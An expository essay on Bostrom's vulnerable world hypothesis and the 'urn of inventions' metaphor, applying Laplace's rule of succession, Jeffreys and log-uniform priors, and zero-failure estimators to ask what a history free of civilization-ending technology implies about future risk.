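# The Urn of Inventions: What a History Without a Civilization-Ending Technology Shows

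## The urn of inventions and what counts as a black ball

The urn of inventions is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's metaphor for technological progress. He pictured human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. He introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated as a working paper in 2018 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. A ball's color represents the invention's effect on the civilization that makes it, and a black ball is a technology that destroys that civilization. People have drawn a great many balls, and none has been black so far. Inferring from this record what remains in the urn is a problem of probability, but the answer depends a good deal on what exactly counts as a black ball.

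Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. FBK Magazine, in *For a Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of oral rehydration solution, which has saved millions of people from dying of diarrheal disease. Others have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. The magazine's example is nuclear fission, which led to both power stations and bombs. Bostrom thinks the draws so far have, on the whole, been overwhelmingly good for people, since the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But he worries that a civilization that draws a black ball has no way to put it back. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes. He attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, not to care or wisdom.

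Bostrom's full definition of a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it", and the last three words exclude some real catastrophes. European ships and weapons ruined many of the indigenous societies of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Bostrom allows that this could be seen as a black-ball event for those peoples, but they had not invented the ships. The safe record covers only civilizations that destroy themselves with their own inventions, and he finds no clear case of that among human civilizations. He also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so a black ball could in principle be a doctrine.

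### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration starts from a real episode. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both take a great deal of money and effort to make, which is largely why only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

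Suppose physics were different, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the method secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he says nothing, they discover the method themselves. Perhaps he gets the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Then the physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what the ban is for, some of them work it out, and eventually one of them talks. Scientists in other countries also make the discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients is no more promising, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

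In any large population, a few people would destroy a city if they easily could, out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, even if punishment were certain and severe. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. None of them could ruin civilization with a single bomb, but several hundred could do so by each destroying one city, even without coordinating.

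Whether a technology is a black ball depends on both how much harm one use does and how many people are able and willing to attempt it, so there is no fixed level of destructive power at which a ball turns black. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a full year to build and yielded only a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive, and the technology might fall short of black. If the same five people could instead spend that year producing and releasing a disease that kills billions, the technology would be black, because one success anywhere would be enough.

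Besides technologies that put weapons into the hands of individuals, Bostrom describes black balls that would reward whichever great power attacked first, give millions of people a small private reason to do damage that adds up, or cause a disaster by accident the first time anyone tried them.

None of this is evidence that the urn contains a black ball. The actual physics was less dangerous, and the ball Szilard helped to draw was gray. But the story makes it hard to dismiss black balls as incoherent or magical, because it changes only one fact about nature, which nobody knew in 1933.

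### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In its simplest form, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's more careful version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, in which governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no mechanism reliably solves problems that require all governments to cooperate. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

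The hypothesis is therefore conditional, and it could be true without civilization being doomed. Bostrom considers far more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance as ways to leave the default condition, but he does not settle whether they would be desirable overall.

The condition also means that a ball's color depends on both the invention and the world that receives it. Bostrom says vulnerabilities can open and close. In the easy-nukes story, the dangerous period begins with the discovery and would end if someone developed an affordable protection against it. One commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the working paper, took this dependence on context as a reason to reject the metaphor. The commenter argued that all balls are gray, because people understand the discoveries that led up to an invention and adjust their laws and policing.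 The point about context seems right, but it is weaker as an objection, since Bostrom's definition already holds the context fixed by asking what happens by default. Whether societies would adjust in time is a further question, and in the easy-nukes story Bostrom tries to describe a case where they could not.

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. That share of the population is more than double the combined share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is also far outside experience, as world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

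These bars are still much lower than the word "destroys" suggests. Bostrom chose them because he wanted to know when the dangers would justify drastic political change, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough. He also defines a stronger hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe, meaning either the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent ruin of its future potential. Other writers use the urn with this higher bar in mind. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a black ball as a technology whose discovery leads to human extinction.

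A probability calculated for one threshold does not apply to another. Any technology that would kill everyone would also meet the 15 percent threshold, but many that might meet it would leave most people alive. An urn can therefore easily hold a black ball in Bostrom's sense but none in the forum post's sense. The threshold also affects what we can infer from a history without a catastrophe, because billions of people would survive to record one that killed 15 percent of humanity, while nobody would survive to record an extinction.

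The EA Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the worry behind the urn metaphor to a 1945 speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell in the House of Lords. Speaking after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell asked whether a scientific society can go on existing or must destroy itself.

Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though it seems to him unreasonable, on the available evidence, "to be at all confident" that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for general readers by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, takes the same position. The position is fairly modest, since someone who gave the hypothesis a probability of 30 percent could accept it. It conflicts only with the view that a black ball is very unlikely. The most obvious support for that view is the safe record, which is part of the available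 evidence. We cannot tell from the metaphor alone whether that record justifies confidence that the hypothesis is false.

### Three questions about the urn

Asking how likely a black ball is can mean at least three things:

- Is the next ball black?
- Will at least one of the next *m* balls be black, where *m* is some stated number of draws?
- Is there any black ball in the urn at all?

The vulnerable world hypothesis answers yes to the last of these questions and doesn't directly answer the other two. The three answers can differ widely. If somebody has looked inside a very large urn and counted one black ball in every thousand, the chance that the next ball is black is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand draws is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and the urn is certain to hold a black ball.

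Nobody knows the black share (the fraction of balls that are black) of the urn of inventions. *A toy model for technological existential risk* points out that when the share is unknown, one cannot calculate the risk over many draws by applying today's estimate to each of them, because every safe draw is a reason to lower the estimate for the next one.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible share of safe balls as equally likely. After *n* draws that were all safe, the formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will be safe too. For 100 safe draws, that is 101/102, or about 99 percent. But if the draws go on forever, the same assumptions give a probability of zero that every future draw will be safe, however long the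 safe record.

A probability of zero looks absurd, and it partly reflects the starting assumption. Haldane, a British scientist, proposed a different rule in 1932 that gives the universal claim a positive probability. A finite urn also makes the probability positive, but it can still be far below the probability that the next ball is safe. Zabell (1989) reports that if all the balls drawn so far share one color, the probability that every ball in the urn does is the number drawn plus one, divided by the total number of balls plus one. After 100 safe draws from an urn of 1,000 balls, this is 101/1,001, or about 10 percent. A person reasoning this way would be 99 percent sure that the next ball is safe and 90 percent sure that the urn contains a black one. These beliefs are consistent because 900 balls are still in the urn.

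If people kept drawing until the urn was empty, any black ball would eventually come out, so the second and third questions would become one. Bostrom says that continued research will eventually reach a black ball if there is one. But for most practical purposes, the number of draws in a limited period matters more. A government planning for the next fifty years has little use for knowing that the urn contains a black ball if nobody will draw it for a million years.

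### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The standard tool for learning from draws is Bayes' theorem, named for the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. Its three main terms are easiest to see with two small urns that look the same from outside. One, the clean urn, holds only white balls. In the other, the mixed urn, one ball in ten is black. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and starts drawing from it, returning each ball and shaking the urn before the next draw. (Inventors cannot return their balls, but in a very large urn this makes almost no difference.)

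Before the first draw, the probability that this is the mixed urn, called the prior, is 50 percent. The first ball is white. The clean urn was certain to yield a white ball and the mixed urn had a 90 percent chance, so the likelihoods are 1 and 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 for the clean urn and 0.45 for the mixed one. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.95 gives about 47 percent, which is the posterior, or the probability of the mixed urn given the white ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the principle that a rational person who learns some evidence, and nothing more, should adopt the posterior as their new degree of belief.

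A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Drawing a white ball does not make it 90 percent probable that the urn is the mixed one, even though the mixed urn gives a white ball with 90 percent probability. The word "likelihood" can be confusing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it an unfortunate choice that statisticians can no longer avoid.

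Longer runs are quicker to calculate with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The probability of drawing ten white balls in a row is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, from the mixed urn and 1 from the clean urn. Prior odds of 1 to 1 on the mixed urn therefore become 0.35 to 1, and its probability drops to about 26 percent.

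That figure depends on the coin toss. If the person had chosen from a room in which nine urns out of ten were clean, the probability of having the mixed urn after the same ten white balls would be about 4 percent. People who agree on the likelihoods can still disagree about the conclusion. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the theorem, any such disagreement comes from a difference in their priors. The urn of inventions was not chosen by a coin toss or from a room of urns, so nothing comparable fixes the prior.

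The conclusion depends just as much on how many black balls the mixed urn is assumed to hold. With the fair coin again, but only one black ball in a thousand, the mixed urn yields ten white balls in a row 99 percent of the time, almost as reliably as the clean one. Seeing ten white balls then lowers the probability that the urn is mixed from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent.

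## What a run of safe draws shows if the draws are random

Each urn in the last example had a known share of black balls. In the urn of inventions that share could be anything from zero to one, so a useful calculation has to weigh every possible share. Two generous assumptions make this easier. The first is that the draws are random, so their order carries no information and early inventions are a fair sample of later ones. The second is that an outside observer records the color of every ball and would survive the drawing of a black one. Both may be false for real inventors, but together they make a run of safe draws as strong as it can be as evidence.

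If a share *t* of the balls is black, each draw is safe with probability 1 − *t*, so in a very large urn the probability of *n* safe draws in a row is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. It is far from obvious how many draws people have made, so this example uses 1,000. If one ball in a hundred is black, the probability of 1,000 safe draws in a row is about 0.004 percent. If one in a thousand is black, it is about 37 percent, and if one in a hundred thousand is black, it is 99 percent. A run of 1,000 safe draws is therefore overwhelming evidence against the first share, mild evidence against the second and almost no evidence against the third.

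### The next draws

Laplace's rule of succession combines these likelihoods with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *t* between zero and one as equally likely. The rule can be derived without calculus by picturing darts that land at random on a line one meter long. The first dart's distance from the left end, in meters, is the black share *t*. Each later dart represents a draw. If it lands to the left of the first dart, which happens with probability *t*, the ball is black. Otherwise the ball is safe.

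After *n* draws, the record is safe only if the first dart is the leftmost of all *n* + 1 darts. Any of them is as likely as any other to be leftmost, so the probability is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that *n* + *m* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe when the first *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one black ball among the next *m* is what remains:

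*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one black ball is 9 percent over the next hundred draws, 50 percent over the next thousand and 90 percent over the next nine thousand. Under this rule, a run of safe draws supports a forecast for about the same number of future draws, and not many more. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that after *n* safe draws, the chance that the next *n* + 1 are also safe is exactly one half, however large *n* is.

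Assuming a 0.1 percent risk for each of the next thousand balls would give a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one unsafe ball, instead of 50 percent, because it ignores that further safe draws would lower the estimated risk.

Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again the next day. Later writers mocked him for it, but the rule is meant for someone who knows only the count of past outcomes. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, defends him by quoting his next sentence, in which Laplace adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what produces days and seasons.

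Almost nobody is in that position with inventions, as the uniform prior shows. Before any draws, it gives an even chance that the first ball is black, which taken literally means that the first tool anyone ever made was as likely as not to destroy its makers. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to think Laplace's figures overstate the danger. Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who popularized Laplace's work, made a similar point in 1847. In a passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues reprint, he says that the probabilities from such rules are "merely minima", which other knowledge may raise. For the urn, these would be minimum probabilities of safety.

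### Estimating a rate from zero failures

Statisticians meet the same problem when something bad could happen but has not yet, as for a surgeon with a perfect record, an airline without a fatal crash or a vaccine trial without a serious side effect. The observed frequency is zero, which is a poor estimate of the risk. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution to the problem of zero counts in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods.

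The best-known shortcut is the rule of three, which estimates how large the black share could be before a safe record became surprising, here meaning less than 5 percent likely. The limit is the share *t* at which (1 − *t*)ⁿ equals 0.05. For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 safe draws the limit is 0.3 percent. If the true share were higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 1,000 draws would be entirely safe.

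That isn't quite a statement about how probable different shares are, but it nearly becomes one with a uniform prior, which gives a 95 percent probability that the share lies below about 3/(*n* + 1). Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, calls the rule robust partly because both frequentist and Bayesian reasoning lead to it. But the Bayesian derivation assumes a uniform prior, and other priors give different limits.

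The usual alternative to the uniform prior is Jeffreys' prior, which gives extra weight to shares of black balls near zero and near one. The first safe draws make shares near one very improbable, but the extra weight near zero remains. This lowers the estimated chance that the next ball is black to 1/(2(*n* + 1)), about half of Laplace's figure, and the 95 percent limit from roughly 3/*n* to 1.9/*n*. After 1,000 safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is 29 percent, compared with 50 percent under the uniform prior.

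Both priors are meant to be "noninformative", adding little to the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that neither is noninformative when the count is zero. They calculated the 95 percent limit for a family of such priors, from the uniform one to priors with nearly all their weight at the two ends. After ten trials without an event, the limit ranged from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on the prior. They say the result can't be called objective when supposedly neutral priors give such different limits.

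Other formulas widen the range. In *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data*, Bailey (1997) examined one from explosives testing, which picks the failure rate that would give an unbroken safe record a 50% chance. The five models he compared gave estimates for long records that differed by a factor of about eight. In *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, Quigley and Revie (2011) proposed a lower estimate and called three standard approaches "unduly pessimistic". In *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, Razzaghi (2002) considered a minimax estimator, which minimizes the largest possible expected error.

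Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied one of the lower formulas, 1/(3*n*), to human extinction. People have survived for about 200,000 years, which gives a risk of roughly two in a million per year. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, and the same formula gives about 0.4 percent per year for them. The second figure is larger only because the record is shorter. Baum gives the calculation as background to an argument he then criticizes, because the formula assumes a constant risk and modern civilization is very different from the Stone Age.

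For the urn after 1,000 safe draws, the formulas give these black shares:

| Method | Formula | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/*n* | 0 |
| Formula used by Baum | 1/(3*n*) | 0.03% |
| Quigley and Revie, as Baum gives it | 1/(2.5*n*) | 0.04% |
| Jeffreys' prior, average | 1/(2(*n* + 1)) | 0.05% |
| Explosives testing (Bailey) | 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) | 0.07% |
| Uniform prior, average (Laplace) | 1/(*n* + 2) | 0.10% |
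| Rule of three, upper limit | 3/*n* | 0.30% |
| Minimax (Razzaghi) | 1/(2(1 + √*n*)) | 1.5% |

The minimax estimate is higher than the others because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. If 1.5 percent of the balls were black, the chance of 1,000 safe draws would be about one in five million. That seems a good reason to ignore this estimator for long records, though it may be useful for short ones. The other nonzero figures are within a factor of nine of each other, and one of them should be higher than the rest because it is an upper limit.

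#### Choosing among the formulas

The literature mostly advises against relying on a formula when other information is available. In one of Razzaghi's examples, researchers gave pregnant mice different doses of a chemical and counted offspring with cleft palates. At the lowest dose, none of 98 had one. The formulas gave estimates of the risk at that dose of 0.5 percent (Jeffreys' prior), 0.7 percent (Bailey) and 4.6 percent (minimax). But at twice the dose 13 percent of the offspring were affected, and at higher doses many more. A curve fitted to all the doses gave a risk of about 2.2 percent at the lowest dose, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 4.6 percent. The first two estimates were below this range, and the third was at the top of it. Razzaghi preferred the minimax estimate in this case but declined to recommend any single method for every case.

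Winkler and colleagues give a medical example in which outside information lowers the estimated risk instead. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 0.15 percent of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for its risk, twelve times the old agent's rate. But a doctor who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and was 95 percent sure beforehand that its risk was below 0.75 percent, would get an upper limit of about 0.11 percent.

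They also warn against using a pessimistic limit as if it were a best estimate. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To find the chance that she was ill, her father needed the rate of false positives, and so far there had been none. The rule of three's upper limit for that rate, though seemingly cautious, gave a 1.8 percent chance of illness, while an average based on everything the authors knew about the test gave 5.3 percent.

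The same mistake exaggerates the danger in the urn. If someone treats the rule of three's upper limit of 0.3 percent as the actual share of black balls, they get a 95 percent risk of drawing one in the next thousand draws, while the uniform prior that supports the limit gives only 50 percent. The remedy is to average the risk over all possible shares, weighted by how probable each one is.

Engineers often get their outside information from similar machines. Atwood and Vaurio (2014) say in *Zero failure data* that pooling such data often gives more accurate results than a noninformative prior. Nobody has data from a second urn of inventions, so the choice of prior has to rest on judgment.

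The rule of three still gives a useful upper limit on the share of black balls. Suppose somebody thinks black balls are more likely to be rare than common, and so never gives a larger share more weight than a smaller one. Whatever the exact shape of this prior, after *n* safe draws they should be at least 95 percent confident that the share is below about 3/*n*. On the assumptions of this section, a thousand safe draws therefore justify considerable confidence that fewer than three balls in a thousand are black. It is harder to learn from the count how much lower the share might be.

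### Whether the urn holds any black ball

The vulnerable world hypothesis in its simplest form is that the urn contains at least one civilization-ending technology, and the record is much weaker evidence against that claim. The English philosopher C. D. Broad worked out why in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918). He imagined drawing counters from a bag without putting them back. He assumed that he was equally likely to draw any counter in the bag, that only the drawing changed the contents, and that every possible number of white counters, from none to all of them, was equally likely at the start. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had solved the same problem in 1799, as Zabell notes, but philosophers usually connect it with Broad.

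Let the urn hold *N* balls. With Broad's prior, the chance that the next *m* draws are all safe is the same as in Laplace's infinite urn, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Asking whether the urn is entirely free of black balls amounts to asking whether all of the *N* − *n* balls still inside are safe. Replacing *m* with *N* − *n* gives Broad's result, the finite-urn formula mentioned earlier:

(*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

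Suppose the urn holds 100,000 balls and people have drawn 1,000, all safe. The next ball has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, but the probability that the urn holds no black balls is 1,001/100,001, or about 1 percent. A person with this prior expects roughly 99 of the remaining 99,000 balls to be black. To become 50 percent confident that the urn holds no black balls, people would have to draw half of the balls without finding a black one.

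Broad concluded that counting favorable cases could be of modest use in predicting the next few, provided those were as likely to turn up as the earlier ones. Counting could not make a general law probable, because the cases people have examined are always a tiny fraction of all cases.

The figure of 1 percent depends on the prior as well as the strength of the evidence. Before the first draw, Broad's prior gave the clean urn a probability of 1 in 100,001, because having no black balls was one of 100,001 equally likely compositions. A thousand safe draws multiplied that tiny probability by about a thousand. Zabell calls this hidden baggage in an assumption that looks neutral, because a hypothesis that starts out very improbable will naturally stay improbable until a large part of the urn is empty.

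Comparing the clean urn with one specific alternative at a time avoids the problem, because the ratio of two likelihoods does not depend on a prior. The table makes this comparison for an urn of 100,000 balls.

| Black balls in the rival urn | Chance of 1,000 safe draws | Likelihood ratio in favor of the clean urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 24,000 |

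In the first row, there is a 99 percent chance that the one black ball is among the 99,000 balls left in the urn after 1,000 draws. The clean urn is certain to produce the same record. The ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so someone who began evenly divided between these two urns would now be 50.3 percent confident in the clean one, and would have learned practically nothing. If the other urn has 1,000 black balls instead of one, the same safe draws almost rule it out.

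Broad (1944) returns to this contrast in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction*, where he compares a bag containing only white counters with an enormous bag containing very few non-white ones. Every draw from the first bag must be white, while each draw from the second has a small chance of being another color. The two bags can still produce the same record for a very long time. A short record without a black ball is good evidence that black balls are rare, but poor evidence that there are none.

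### A positive prior for the clean urn

Laplace's rule makes disaster certain if people go on drawing forever from an inexhaustible urn, because the chance of disaster in the next *m* draws after *n* safe ones, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), approaches 1 as *m* grows. The same reasoning has been applied to sunrises. The German philosopher Bobeck calculated the chance that the sun would rise every day for another 4,000 years, given 5,000 years of daily sunrises, and Zabell corrects his figure to 56 percent. Since the rule also makes it certain that the sun will eventually fail to rise, it is a weak reason to expect civilization to end.

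One response is to accept the result, as De Morgan did in 1838 when he wrote that no finite experience can justify any probability that the future will match the past forever. Zabell calls this "stonewalling". The position is consistent, but it makes the certainty of disaster look like a discovery, when the uniform prior already implied it before the first draw. That prior spreads its probability smoothly over all the shares between zero and one, so the single point *t* = 0 gets none. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, using such a prior amounts to denying without evidence that any general law is true. Multiplying a prior of zero by any likelihood still gives zero, so no run of safe draws can raise the probability above zero.

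Within a year of Broad's paper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published a simple repair. They reserved part of the prior for the general law itself and spread only the rest over the other possibilities. For the urn, this means giving "no black balls" a positive probability from the start, which safe draws can then raise. A clean urn yields *n* safe draws with certainty. If there are black balls and their share is uniformly distributed, the probability of the same record is 1/(*n* + 1), as in the darts example. The likelihood ratio in favor of the clean urn is therefore *n* + 1.

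If the probability that the urn is clean starts at 50 percent, it rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe draws. After 100 safe draws it is 99 percent, the same figure that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives for the hypothesis that all ravens are black after 100 ravens have been observed, all black. Under Haldane's rule, which starts from this kind of prior, the chance that the next draw is unsafe falls roughly as 1/*n*². After 1,000 safe draws it is about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Laplace's rule.

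So the objection succeeds against Laplace's prior. It doesn't show that civilization is safe, because repairing the prior means choosing how much probability to give the clean urn and how to spread the rest. The second choice greatly affects the result.

#### Why rare black balls matter so much

Suppose a skeptic gives a prior probability of only 10 percent to the urn being clean, meaning that it has no black balls. If the other 90 percent is spread uniformly over the possible black shares, 1,000 safe draws, each standing for an invention, favor the clean urn by 1,001 to 1. The odds on a clean urn move from 9 to 1 against to about 111 to 1 in favor, a posterior probability of 99 percent.

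Another prior keeps the 10 percent on a clean urn but spreads the other 90 percent log-uniformly over shares between one in a billion and one. A log-uniform prior gives every tenfold range the same probability, so a share between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as a share between one in a hundred and one in ten. This suits somebody who doesn't know even the order of magnitude. There are nine such ranges, and each gets 10 percent, the same as the clean urn. After the same 1,000 safe draws, the probability of a clean urn is only about 15 percent.

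| Black share | Before any draws | After 1,000 safe draws |
|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 10% | 14.8% |
| One in a billion to one in a million | 30% | 44.4% |
| One in a million to one in 100,000 | 10% | 14.8% |
| One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | 10% | 14.3% |
| One in 10,000 to one in 1,000 | 10% | 10.3% |
| One in 1,000 to one in 100 | 10% | 1.4% |
| More than one in 100 | 20% | Almost 0 |

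The run of safe draws practically rules out black-ball shares above one in a hundred and makes those just below that very unlikely. The probability these hypotheses lose goes to the others in proportion to how well each one predicted the safe draws. Shares below one in 100,000 predicted them almost as well as a clean urn, so their probability rises by almost the same factor. The clean urn rises from 10 to 15 percent only because the hypotheses in which black balls are common have been practically eliminated.

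The uniform prior gives a different answer because it puts very little probability on black balls being present but rare. If there are any, it puts 99 percent of the probability on their share being above one in a hundred and only 0.1 percent on it being below one in a thousand. Once the record rules out common black balls, nearly all the remaining probability is on a clean urn. The apparent proof that the urn is clean therefore comes mostly from assuming that any black balls would be common.

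Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula that shows the change from one case to the other. They replace the uniform distribution with a family of distributions, set by a number α, in which the average share of black balls is 1/(α + 1). After *n* safe draws, the likelihood ratio in favor of the general law is then *n*/α + 1. With α = 1, the uniform case, 1,000 safe draws give a ratio of 1,001. With α = 1,000, where the average share is about one in a thousand, the ratio is 2. With α = 100,000 it is 1.01, the same as for a single black ball among 100,000. In general, a run of safe draws is informative about whether black balls exist only when it is at least as long as the number of draws in which one would expect to meet a black ball.

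The lower end of the log-uniform range is arbitrary, and raising it far enough changes the result. The posterior for the clean urn is about 13 percent if the range starts at one in a trillion and about 20 percent if it starts at one in a million, and neither changes the conclusion. But if the range starts at one in a thousand, the posterior rises to 78 percent, because that prior excludes the shares that are too small to test with 1,000 draws. With the original range, even a million safe draws would raise the posterior to only about 27 percent, since each tenfold increase in the record removes only about one more of the nine ranges.

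#### What the priors imply for forecasts

For planning, the risk over a limited number of draws matters more than the probability that the urn contains a civilization-ending technology. The next table gives both for a very large urn after 1,000 safe draws.

| Prior | No black balls at all | Next ball black | At least one black in next 1,000 | At least one black in next million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
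| Uniform (Laplace) | 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0 | 0.05% | 29% | 97% |
| 10% on none, rest uniform | 99% | 0.0009% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% on none, rest log-uniform | 15% | 0.006% | 4.5% | 44% |

Under all four priors, the next ball is very likely to be safe. Over the next thousand draws, however, the risk ranges from less than half a percent to an even chance, even though the record is the same in each case. The last row shows that someone can be confident a black ball exists without expecting to draw one soon. A person with this prior is 85 percent confident that one exists but sees only a 4.5 percent chance of drawing one in the next thousand draws, less than a tenth of the chance under Laplace's rule. Over the next million draws, the chance rises to 44 percent.

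#### Where a prior for the clean urn could come from

Singpurwalla and Lai wrote *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) after two Boeing 737 Max crashes that press reports blamed on software. They argue that whether an unbroken run of successful tests is enough to certify a product depends on the prior one starts with. With some priors, a few successes are enough for near-certainty, and they think such a prior suits software that engineers have already tested and debugged. They add that an opponent could challenge the use of such a prior in an adversarial setting.

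Nobody searched the urn of inventions beforehand and took out the dangerous balls, so the reason for an optimistic prior about debugged software is missing here. Ravens also give better grounds for generalizing than inventions do, because they share an ancestry and a biology, which makes it plausible that one cause gives them all the same color. De Morgan thought that even a single instance could count for a lot when people already had strong grounds to expect a uniform law. Inventions such as oral rehydration solution and nuclear fission have much less in common than two ravens do.

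There could still be a general reason why no invention is black. Perhaps large-scale destruction always takes resources that only a few large organizations have, as it does with plutonium. If there were good evidence for such a law, it would justify a high prior that the urn has no black balls, and the safe record would add support. But Bostrom's easy-nukes story directly challenges this idea, since nobody in 1933 knew of a law that ruled out easily made nuclear weapons. Broad (1920), in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, took a similar view of induction in general. He thought that the laws of probability and the usual assumptions about equally likely cases could not justify a strong belief in any law, and that some further proposition about nature seemed necessary. For the urn, such a proposition would have to come from studying how inventions cause harm, because a count of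 safe draws cannot supply it.

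## How many draws have been made and how many are coming

The calculations so far assumed 1,000 draws only for convenience. Nobody knows how many draws people have made, and Bostrom does not say what counts as one draw. The steam engine might be one draw, or one for each of its parts, or one for every improvement to it. A forecast for the next century also needs the number of draws still to come, which is no easier to define.

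### Four clocks for the next century

Robert Harling tried to get around this problem in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, which he posted in November 2020. He used time or resources in place of draws, since inventions take both. He then applied Laplace's rule, under which, after *n* safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). In his model a black ball causes human extinction, and each result is the probability of that happening within a hundred years.

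Harling started with one draw for every year since farming began, about 10,000 years ago. Because invention has sped up, he also tried starting the count about 250 years ago. To allow for population growth, he then counted person-years, or single years of one person's life. Finally, he counted every $1 billion of world GDP as a draw and assumed the economy would grow by 2 percent a year.

| Clock | Past draws (*n*) | Next century (*m*) | Ratio *m*/*n* | Risk, Laplace's rule | Risk, log-uniform prior |
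|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| Years since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28.5% | 2.2% |
| Person-years since 1750 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 1.6 | 62% | 6.2% |
| GDP since 1750, in $ billions | 3.94 × 10⁶ | 3.76 × 10⁷ | 9.5 | 90.5% | 15% |

The figures for Laplace's rule match the post's, apart from rounding. The post makes one slip, first putting the next century's person-years at 10 × 10¹² and then using 10¹² in the calculation. The smaller number must be intended, because ten billion people living for a hundred years make 10¹² person-years. The larger number would require a hundred billion people and would raise the risk to 94 percent.

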